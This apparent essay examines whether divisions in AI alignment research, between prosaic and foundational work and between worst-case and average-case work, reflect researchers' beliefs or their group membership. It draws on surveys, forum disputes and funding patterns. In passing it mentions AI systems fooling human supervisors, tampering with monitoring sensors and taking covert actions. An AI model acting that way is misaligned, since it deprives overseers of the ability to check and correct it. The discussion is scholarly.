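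These lists are limited because the reviewers took names largely from papers, and a co-author may have contributed only an experiment. The reviewers also warn that a person's absence from a list is not strong evidence that the person is irrelevant. But if target cases marked separate camps, prominent researchers would seldom appear at both ends of the scale.

The agendas counted are partly social groupings. The reviewers say an agenda may consist of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". In 2025 they tried to group work less by leader and more by type of solution than they had in 2024, when a code given to an agenda was closer to a code given to a person and that person's colleagues.

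### No code for prosaic or foundational

The review has no code that separates prosaic from foundational research. "Maths or philosophy" is a poor substitute, because only two agendas have it as their sole approach. Agent foundations, tiling agents and the learning-theoretic agenda all share the code "cognitive" with attempts to reverse-engineer today's networks.

A third code doesn't show whether an agenda is prosaic or foundational. It links each agenda to the problems its success would help with, from a list of 13 that Dalrymple published in 2023. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), the most common are that goals may generalise badly to new situations (29 agendas), that a superintelligence could fool human supervisors (26) and that human values are hard to specify (24). Any of these could apply to a scaled-up language model or to an AI of an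 unknown design.

The word "prosaic" appears in the published forum version. A cross-reference under the agenda for guiding a model's weights during pretraining lists "prosaic alignment" next to "alignment-by-default". The word also appears in a remark that Chinese companies often don't attempt to be safe, "not even in the prosaic safeguards sense". Both uses are closer to the later meaning, ordinary precautions for current models, than to Christiano's claim about how developers would build powerful AI.

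Sorting the review's 18 worst-case agendas by hand gives a rough version of the missing code. Five concern agents or minds in general: agent foundations, tiling agents, the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions, and formal models of how future AGI would behave. One, Byrnes's work on brain-like AI, assumes an architecture different from today's. The other 12, including control, debate, reverse engineering and tests for hidden messages, concern networks like today's or systems that contain them. Most worst-case agendas in the review are therefore prosaic, and a worst-case label is weak evidence of which kind of AI a researcher has in mind.

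None of the 25 average-case agendas is foundational. Natural abstractions, the most plausible candidate for being both, is coded as worst-case. The reviewers' definition of the average case made this result likely because it includes assumptions about language models, such as that a model's written reasoning can be trusted and that pretraining supplies human values. Researchers developing a theory meant to hold for any mind have little reason to make these assumptions.

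## Surveys of what the camps believe about timelines and difficulty

The 2025 review records what its editors think each research programme is for, which is poor evidence of what the researchers themselves expect. Several surveys have asked researchers directly. Their answers can be used to test the belief hypothesis, which holds that the labels follow real disagreements about when powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align.

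If the hypothesis is right, forecasts should differ more between camps than within them. Suppose the average P(doom) is 30 per cent in one camp and 60 per cent in a second, and forecasts in each camp follow a bell curve. A random member of the second camp will give a higher figure than a random member of the first about 98 per cent of the time if the standard deviation in each camp is 10 points, but only about 80 per cent of the time if it is 25 points. With the larger spread, a person's camp is a much weaker guide to their forecast.

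If researchers choose a method because of their forecasts, the forecasts should also come first. Some people join a research group because they already share its forecasts, while others join for the job or the supervisor and adopt the forecasts later. Both kinds of people would give the same answers in a survey unless it began before they entered the field.

### Differences between employers in 2021

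In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. He approached MIRI's research team, OpenAI and some people who had recently left it, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, and university groups at Oxford and Berkeley. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger 2021) reports 44 replies, a response rate of about 38 per cent.

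Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was too little technical safety research, compared with a world in which, for example, ten thousand well-organised researchers had worked on the problem for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing "what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

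| Respondents | Number | Too little research: mean (median) | AI not doing what deployers wanted: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% (80%) | 80% (70%) |
| Other named employers | 22 | 19% (10%) | 28% (26%) |
| Everyone, including 17 who named no employer | 44 | 30% (20%) | 40% (30%) |

The gap of about 50 percentage points between MIRI respondents and those from other employers on the second question is the best evidence for the belief hypothesis in any of the surveys. Including the five MIRI respondents raises the average for the 27 people who named an employer from 28 to 37 per cent.

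However, 17 of the people Bensinger wrote to worked at MIRI, and 12 of them either did not reply or did not name their employer. If those 12 averaged 30 per cent, MIRI's true average would be about 45 per cent. MIRI is also an imperfect stand-in for the foundational camp, because in 2021 it supported agent foundations only on a small scale. Bensinger asked people whether they had done a lot of technical safety research or a lot of governance and strategy work, but not which kind of technical research they did or when they expected AGI.

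The answers depended heavily on how respondents interpreted the questions. One respondent gave 50 per cent for the second question but said that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15. That 35-point difference is more than half the gap between MIRI and everyone else. Across the survey, answers to the second question ranged from 2 to 96 per cent.

An earlier survey shows how much the results also depend on who replies. In August 2020 another team asked 135 safety and governance researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The 75 who answered gave a mean of 23 per cent and a median of 10 per cent. These figures were lower than Bensinger's, though they should have been higher because the question covered misuse as well as misalignment. One possible reason is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The list of answers may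 also have made low probabilities seem normal, since it had 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90.

### Surveys of 2024 and 2025

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme, recruited them mostly through posts on two internet forums, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements, then guessed how much other alignment researchers would agree.

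Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, although they thought that their colleagues did. They rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising research, followed by prosaic methods such as fine-tuning, then plans to have AI solve the problem, and finally theoretical work. Theory's low rating in this group might suggest that long timelines do not lead people to theory, but five years is still short for a theoretical programme, and the people who expected AGI soonest may have been the ones who disliked theory most.

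AE Studio did find one indirect link. Respondents who more strongly preferred a small payment now to a larger one later were slightly more favourable to theory. AE Studio suggests that people who discount the future more feel less urgency about alignment. The correlation was 0.19, so payment preference accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in support for theory. The survey was exploratory, and a correlation this strong would turn up by chance in about three of every hundred comparisons.

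The researchers were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they had expected one another to be. Bensinger, too, overestimated researchers' pessimism. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 per cent. In his own survey four years later, 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted this description (58 per cent) did so. People in the field seem to think their colleagues are gloomier and more hurried than they are, so a camp's reputation is a poor guide to what its members believe.

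Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a wider group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
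| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated, future systems would have no goals of their own, and people could always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field compares this division to Jacob Steinhardt's, between an engineering approach that starts from existing systems and a philosophical one that starts from the limit of very advanced AI. Steinhardt's division is close to that between prosaic and foundational research, but Field's clusters mostly separate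 safety researchers from other people. In his survey, safety researchers were also the group most inclined to accept the prosaic assumption that existing methods can produce AGI.

The nine average scores for those researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven took part. Most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also attended. The survey cannot show differences between camps within safety research, and its question about timelines asked when people *wanted* someone to build AGI, not when they expected it.

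In Field's survey, respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek similar means such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. He also gave each respondent one of four short passages about AI and asked for their ratings again, which hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support his explanation.

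To test the belief hypothesis properly, a survey would have to link each respondent's research area to their forecasts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came close to recording research areas in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of safety and security research, encouraging them to rate only areas they knew, and 53 replied. Respondents rated importance (how much success would reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (how much progress $10 million would buy in two years).

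Evaluation and monitoring ranked near the top, and theoretical work ranked lower. Respondents thought eight areas, including ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, were highly important but too hard for that budget. A two-year limit puts slow research at a disadvantage whatever people believe about timelines. The samples were also tiny, with three or four people rating the top area. O'Brien and colleagues do not connect these ratings with forecasts of AGI or catastrophe, and none of the other surveys records both researchers' technical areas and those forecasts.

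### Leaders of the field in early 2026

The most recent large set of forecasts dates from February 2026, when the organisers of a conference on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of answers ranged from 2031 to 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical work.

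People with shorter timelines tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6 per cent of the variation in those estimates. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are therefore largely separate from beliefs about how difficult it will be to align and how dangerous it will be.

Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. This gives the belief hypothesis some support, but the question was about which dangers deserve money. People who agree that misalignment deserves more can still disagree about whether to study language models or decision theory.

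Some readers criticised the sample. One estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and objected that the organisers had given them memos promoting particular priorities. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another reader argued that people who think AGI is remote seldom become leaders in AI safety. If so, the conference left out many people with the longest timelines, and the close agreement partly reflects who attends such events.

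### What individuals have said

When AI Impacts interviewed Christiano in August 2019, he estimated that alignment failures would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 per cent, and by more if AI came soon. He thought this was lower than anyone at MIRI would estimate and higher than almost everyone else in the world would. He reasoned that few problems can be so serious, because if a hundred separate problems each destroyed a tenth of the future's value, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, would be left. He also listed several ways disaster might be avoided. There might be no real problem, ordinary effort might solve it, theorists might solve it in advance, or people might decline to build a dangerous system.

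Christiano and MIRI differed over how to interpret the lack of a convincing argument that alignment is very hard. Christiano thought MIRI regarded the difficulty as already known, and so saw its failure to persuade others as a bad sign for the future. He was not yet convinced himself, so he was not surprised that others weren't. If alignment turned out to be very hard, he expected better evidence to appear and people to respond to it. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem were insoluble and nobody could ever make a clearer case for this than MIRI already had.

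He also named evidence that would change his mind, such as an AI that pretended to be cooperative despite modest efforts to prevent it. OpenAI has since found some evidence of this kind in the covert actions of its reasoning models. His 2026 estimate of a 20 to 30 per cent chance of AI takeover is higher than his 2019 figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because the earlier one measured lost value and covered only systems that were not trying to do what people wanted.

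Definitions also affect published lists of P(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Christiano at about 50 per cent, far above his own figures for misalignment and takeover. The figures need not conflict, because P(doom) can include war, misuse and other disasters. The same list puts Yudkowsky at almost 100 per cent and Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, at 5 to 50 per cent. Christiano warned in 2019 that his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again.

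The foundational camp's best-known leaders remain nearly certain of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's P(doom) is near 100 per cent, and MIRI said in 2024 that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments intervened. Views inside the companies vary more. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* collects statements by the leaders of five large AI companies, whose estimates of P(doom) run from about zero to 25 per cent. Hubinger and the more pessimistic company leaders give estimates closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, and all of them expect developers to build powerful AI by scaling up present methods.

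### Whether timelines have come together

By early 2026 the camps had similar timelines, despite their very different reputations. The median answer in MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers was nine years, which implies 2032. The leaders surveyed in 2026, most of whom work elsewhere, gave 2033. The two groups used different definitions, though, and some of the 2026 respondents said their dates would be one to three years earlier if AGI meant only work done on a computer.

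This is harder to attribute to the fast progress of 2026. The conference survey took place in February, before most of the year's advances, and no published survey has asked the same people more than once. In 2024 most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and in 2026 only 22 per cent of the conference group thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2030. These results are consistent with little change between the two surveys, although the samples differ.

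Individual uncertainty is also much larger than the gaps between groups. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasting group is known for its short timelines, gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2195. The same range for his colleague Eli Lifland ran from 2028 to 2165. Two people whose medians are five years apart may therefore have forecasts that largely overlap.

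Gillen's team took up agent foundations in 2026 with much the same forecast that had led MIRI to give it up. So even if timelines did converge during the year, they do not seem to determine which methods researchers choose.

### Why a forecast need not settle the method

A person's estimate of difficulty need not determine which cases the person works on either. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a reason based on a simple model, in which the probability of success, p, depends on the gap between the progress made, a, and the difficulty of the problem, d:

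p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

This is the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The value of a little more progress is the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. An advance that would raise the chance of success from 50 to 52.5 per cent would raise it from 1 per cent to only about 1.1 per cent, or from 99 to about 99.1.

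Two researchers with opposite forecasts can therefore have the same reason to work on the same scenario. In this invented example, each thinks that a middling scenario has a 20 per cent chance of being the real one:

| | Scenario | Its probability | Chance of success in it | Value of extra progress aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Easy | 80% | 99% | 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008 |
| Optimist | Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
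| Pessimist | Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Pessimist | Nearly hopeless | 80% | 1% | 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008 |

The optimist's P(doom) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11 per cent, and the pessimist's is about 89 per cent. Both should still prefer to work on the middling scenario, where their work is about six times as valuable. The optimist will describe this as preparing for a bad case, and the pessimist as hoping for a good one. Because both choose the same problem, an observer could not infer their forecasts from that choice.

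This simplified model assumes that equal effort produces equal progress in every scenario, although few people may be working on one and hundreds on another. The factor of 25 also depends on the logistic curve. With a cumulative normal curve, the slope would be about 15 times smaller at 1 per cent than at 50 per cent. The general conclusion holds for any curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, but it fails for people who think every scenario is nearly hopeless, because under the model they have little reason to choose any of them.

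Christiano fits the optimist's half of the argument because he regards ARC's work as a backup in case existing methods fail. Shlegeris lists the optimist's reasoning among several reasons for assuming the worst, and thinks it applies to many other researchers too. He credits Yudkowsky with the pessimist's half. In Yudkowsky's example, a security expert sees no point in helping a careless project make small improvements, because its chance of building a secure system is too close to zero. MIRI's campaign for a halt can be seen in the same way, as work on the milder futures in which governments stop dangerous projects.

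Uncertainty about timelines can also justify more than one method. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that a wide range of dates for AGI is plausible, including dates before 2030, and conclude that developers need measures they can put in place at any time. They also write that slower foundational work could bring greater safety benefits, so the same forecast gives a large organisation reason to do both. Individuals usually have to choose one, and because a good theorist may be a poor engineer, they may choose according to their skills rather than their timelines.

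### Cause and effect

The survey results support a modest form of the belief hypothesis. In 2021, people at MIRI thought alignment was much harder than people elsewhere did, and the choice of five respondents probably does not explain all of the 50-point gap. There is no comparable evidence for timelines, nor for the line between worst-case and average-case work, since no survey has asked people which of those two standards they apply to their own research.

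Even the gap over difficulty does not show that researchers formed their beliefs before choosing an employer. MIRI was founded by people who came to think that AI was extremely dangerous, and a person who found this implausible had little reason to apply for a job there. People who joined then spent years among colleagues who took the danger for granted. Selection and persuasion both widen the gap between employers, and a single survey cannot separate them. Because replies were voluntary, the survey may also exaggerate the gap if people with strong views were more willing to answer. Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities also left many more comments.

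Some of the missing analysis would be easy to do. AE Studio published its anonymised survey data, in which the same people say whether they expect AGI within five years and how promising they find each kind of research, so anyone can check whether the two answers are correlated. In 2026 the alignment group CaML began polling a panel of 15 on disputed questions about alignment, but the panel is too small to compare camps, and it includes a philosopher and a well-known blogger as well as technical researchers.

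A better survey would ask people what they work on, which standard they apply, when they expect AGI and how likely they think catastrophe is, then ask them again a few years later. The most informative group would be students who have not yet joined any organisation. If their early forecasts predicted which programme they later chose, that would be good evidence for the belief hypothesis. If their forecasts moved towards those of their new colleagues only after they were hired, the membership hypothesis would explain the results better.

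## The 2024 "postmortem" dispute and labels as signs of membership

No such survey exists yet, but public disputes are another kind of evidence, because each side has to say what it thinks is wrong with the other. In December 2024 John Wentworth, who began the natural abstractions programme, started one by writing that most alignment researchers were working on the wrong problems.

### Wentworth's diagnosis

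Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares his colleagues to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most researchers pick problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. Instead of arguing for this in the post, he refers readers to earlier essays by himself and Soares and concentrates on how the field got into this state.

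His main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), learns why it is hard, rightly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob takes up debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's output is easy to see even though its effect on safety is hard to measure.

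To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on a tractable one, and that each year 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second carry on. After three years, about 3 people (50 × 0.4³) are still working on the hard problem and about 26 (50 × 0.8³) on the tractable one. The even split has become about eight to one, although nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more. But the same thing would happen if the tractable problem were the right one to work on, as Wentworth acknowledges, so selection could explain why the field looks as it does but cannot show that the field is wrong.

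Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. In his story, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy, so he consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but Paul's can be stretched to allow it, so Sam adopts Paul's. His staff end up with a version even more favorable to racing. This is a guess about motives, and Wentworth offers no evidence that any company chose its strategy this way.

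He also thinks that people flinch away from hard problems. In his example, a newcomer called Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so she goes back to something easier and justifies it afterwards. She might say that her work will help align near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem. According to Wentworth, someone who has flinched will always find another justification. That makes his claim very hard to refute, because he can treat any reason a researcher gives as a rationalisation.

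He mostly blames recruitment. He says the field has drawn newcomers mainly from university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He thinks their typical members, undergraduates in science and engineering, are too inexperienced to find a way into the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He says the knowledge matters more than the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wants these recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that their colleagues reward progress on the core problems. He saw the beginnings of one at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

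### The replies

In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao agreed that much prosaic work was streetlighting but thought Wentworth was judging the field against an impossible ideal. Gao recalled that many language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that made no progress towards real understanding, and that some still did so long after GPT models had begun to prove them wrong. He also pointed out that most work in any field is poor. Wentworth replied that in alignment the most *popular* work was poor, and proposed testing a piece of work by asking whether it would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, with all the changes that would bring.

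Gao answered that the most popular work on AI capabilities had also long been the wrong work. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on scaling laws. When GPT-2 came out, it was unclear whether its ability to write a news story about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence or an amusing dead end. If so, experts at the time could not have applied Wentworth's test with any confidence, and the test may be no easier to apply to alignment now.

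In a later review of the post, one reader wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Suppose a hard problem accounts for 60 per cent of the danger and a researcher has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, while an easier one accounts for 10 per cent and the researcher has a 20 per cent chance of solving it. Working on the hard problem reduces the expected danger by 0.6 percentage points, and working on the easier one reduces it by 2. With those chances, the hard problem is the better choice only if the easier one accounts for less than 3 per cent of the danger. Wentworth believes that the easier problems account for almost none of it, so the dispute depends on a technical judgment that he takes for granted in the post.

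The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The review gives no figures, but if the reviewer is right, Wentworth's recruitment explanation is much weaker.

The story of Alice and Bob also drew an objection to the worst-case standard behind it. One commenter called Wentworth's claims about ELK and debate massively overconfident because they rested on theoretical worst-case objections. Such objections do not rule out a patchwork of imperfect methods, and the commenter would have given up on the two problems only if someone had shown that even a patchwork must fail. Whether Alice was right to stop therefore depends on whether a researcher should abandon a method after finding one plausible case that defeats it.

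Not all theorists sided with Wentworth. One of ILIAD's organisers wrote a parody in which a physicist called John, who needs to write a postmortem, chooses "provocative dismissal" over "careful charitable engagement" because it lets him write from an armchair. The organiser thought mainstream work on interpretability and debate was valuable, and disliked having the conference drawn into what he saw as a culture war.

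### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn uses the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists distinguish their work from other people's. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked what scientists gain by drawing this line, whereas philosophers had long looked for the feature that sets science apart. Scientists credit science with qualities that make it compare well with a rival, and in return may gain authority, money, jobs or freedom from political interference.

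One of his cases is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London in the late 19th century, when British scientists had few jobs and little money. Their rivals included the Church and engineers. Clergymen took the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid as a sign that the nation's prayers had worked, and Tyndall supported a proposal to have the country pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. Engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists, so many people saw no reason to pay for research. Gieryn argues that scientists describe their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best supports their claim against the rival they face.

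If the labels in alignment are boundary-work, they should match a researcher's employer, mentor, forum and funder more closely than the researcher's stated beliefs. They should also carry praise or blame, and people should change where the boundaries fall when it suits their case. Such changes would be stronger evidence of boundary-work than blame, because someone who sincerely thinks a method is useless will also criticise it.

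Wentworth had said that people in prosaic alignment were making no progress on the hard problems. When Gao offered interpretability as a possible exception during their exchange, Wentworth largely agreed, and thought the field might handle the core problems if it had ten times as much time. But he said he did not usually count interpretability as prosaic, because it was "quite different in terms of culture and mindset". By Christiano's definition, research on the internals of today's networks is prosaic if it assumes that developers will scale up the same methods. Wentworth kept his general claim by excluding interpretability from the category, and he based the exclusion on the kind of people who do the work.

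Critics have also put Christiano on both sides of the line, each placing him opposite their own approach. In Wentworth's story, Christiano's ideas suit a company in a hurry. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the opposite complaint, that his work on heuristic arguments amounts to "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". The essay argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably be similar.

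Gieryn's idea does not fit the dispute perfectly. The scientists Gieryn described were addressing the public and politicians, while Wentworth was writing for other researchers and apologised to the ones he criticised. Still, Wentworth's remedy would have brought more recruits and attention to the kind of work he does.

### Publication and training

The clearest social boundary is the one around AI safety as a whole. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until recently most academics considered alignment a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in the field often publish on preprint servers or LessWrong instead of in journals. The field's definition is also disputed. On a simple account, any project that aims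 to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this account fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

Within AI safety, the choice of venue separates the camps much less. Wentworth, Christiano, Altair and Redwood's researchers have all posted on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. Existing Forum members admit new ones based on trust, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This favours people already known to the group, whichever kind of research they do. Counting each programme's papers and posts by venue would be a better test of how far the camps publish separately.

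Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also influence where people publish. Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. If people who expect AGI soon prefer quick posts, researchers could be publishing in different places because their forecasts differ.

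Inside companies, the employer has a more direct effect. A former OpenAI employee said anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers mainly for how they would look, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Employees might therefore do less research that makes AI look dangerous, whatever they privately believe.

The membership hypothesis has better support in training, where newcomers depend on a few programmes and mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares its admission rate with Harvard's. Personal acquaintance also affects selection on the foundational side. When choosing people for Dovetail, Altair found it much easier to assess those he already knew than a stranger from the internet. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a doctoral student in physics wrote that AI would probably kill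 everyone and that they wanted to help, but the only route they could see was MATS, which "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research". The student had formed a view of the danger and picked up one camp's word for the other's work before joining any organisation.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, identifies four channels through which the AI safety community passes on its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. ARC's ELK prize is an example of the last. All four can spread arguments as well as loyalties. The study treats AI safety as one community, so it better explains how outsiders come to worry about superintelligence than how newcomers choose between, say, language models and decision theory.

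### Patronage

Funding is concentrated enough to influence what people study. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of the field's training, including MATS.

Mechanistic interpretability is the best example of people with similar skills taking different labels depending on who trained and paid them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some university researchers in language processing had taken it up partly because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to give grants to. Other language processing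 researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with academic venues.

However, funders do not divide neatly between prosaic and foundational work. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution also supports former members of MIRI's agent foundations team, which would be hard to explain if funders mostly rewarded membership of a prosaic camp. Agent foundations is only a small part of Resolution's work, though.

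### Ngo's two vocabularies

Ngo (2026) argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that alignment researchers and mainstream machine-learning researchers long failed to understand each other because they used different concepts. Machine-learning researchers used to give an agent its goal by writing a reward function, so the idea of telling an AI what to do in ordinary language made little sense to them. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, made little sense to them either. Language models made both ideas useful, and Ngo thinks machine-learning researchers then added them to their vocabulary without rethinking the rest of it.

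Many alignment researchers, including Ngo, tried to translate their ideas into machine-learning terms. Ngo now considers much of this effort a mistake and says that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pushed hard for it. If so, the funder influenced which concepts researchers used as well as which projects they could afford.

Ngo thinks the alignment community has since become stuck in its own vocabulary. He considers terms such as "scheming", "P(doom)" and "alignment research" too vague to think with, though he had tried to define the last of these in 2024. He divides the community into people closer to effective altruism, who include most company safety teams and have most of the money and jobs, and people closer to LessWrong. He claims that nearly everyone producing important new concepts works at some distance from the first group. He praises both MIRI's former agent foundations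 team, who are foundational researchers, and several writers who study the personas of today's language models. His division by affiliation therefore does not match the one between prosaic and foundational work.

One commenter called the work on personas "unfalsifiable just so stories". Though cynical about ordinary safety work at companies, the commenter thought it did more good than the persona work, because the alignment of current models matters more if AI soon begins to improve itself. This argument depends on timelines, as the belief hypothesis predicts. Another commenter worried that the essay would polarise people along group lines, and denied that Anthropic's researchers had only just begun to take personas seriously.

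### People who moved

When a researcher changes camp, the order of events can show whether a new belief led to the move or followed it. The best-documented moves are these:

| Who | The move | What changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | From building more capable models to alignment | Belief. Ngo's impression is that Sutskever moved largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously after a talk by Ajeya Cotra. |
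| MIRI's leaders | From agent foundations to policy | Belief, by their own account. They stayed at MIRI. |
| Demski and Garrabrant | From MIRI to independent work, then Resolution | Employer. They went on with much the same research. |
| Christiano | From OpenAI to ARC, then a US government AI centre, then back to ARC | Employer. He kept his interest in worst-case methods. |
| Hilton | From RL at OpenAI to theory at ARC | Unclear |
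| Ngo | From translating alignment ideas for machine-learning researchers to regretting it | Unclear. He criticised one such project while at OpenAI, but does not date the wider change. |

No one in these cases clearly changed their beliefs because of a new employer. That counts against the simplest form of the membership hypothesis, but all of these people were prominent enough to choose their work or attract funding for it. A newcomer with one offer has much less freedom, and newcomers' changes of mind rarely leave a public record.

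MIRI's move to policy also resembles Alice's move into governance. One commenter under Wentworth's post, who had received support from MIRI, thought this had damaged the whole approach. When the best-known institute gave up, many people concluded that research of that kind was doomed. They were judging the work by the institution associated with it, as the idea of boundary-work predicts, although an expert's loss of hope is some evidence of how hard the problem is.

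### Arguments that come with membership

It can be hard to tell whether people hold a view because they belong to a group or because they find its arguments convincing, since mentors also teach arguments. For example, Sutskever heard Cotra's talk at work, and Cotra was already in the alignment community, but on Ngo's account the talk's content persuaded him to change direction. A student who leaves MATS with a mentor's opinions may have copied them, or may have spent months examining the reasons for them.

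Groups can also form around real disagreements. In an essay that Wentworth cites, Soares gives a technical argument that most current proposals neglect the central problem. He expects an AI's abilities to start generalising very widely at some point while its alignment generalises much less well, so properties that held before may break. If he is right, experiments on weaker models could be falsely reassuring, and people who believe this have good reason to work apart from people who don't. Whether he is right doesn't depend on what he gains by making the claim.

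The separation could then prolong the disagreement. Wentworth wants a separate community so that colleagues there will reward different work, but its members would also hear fewer objections. He conceded that interpretability was promising while arguing with an interpretability researcher on a forum they both used.
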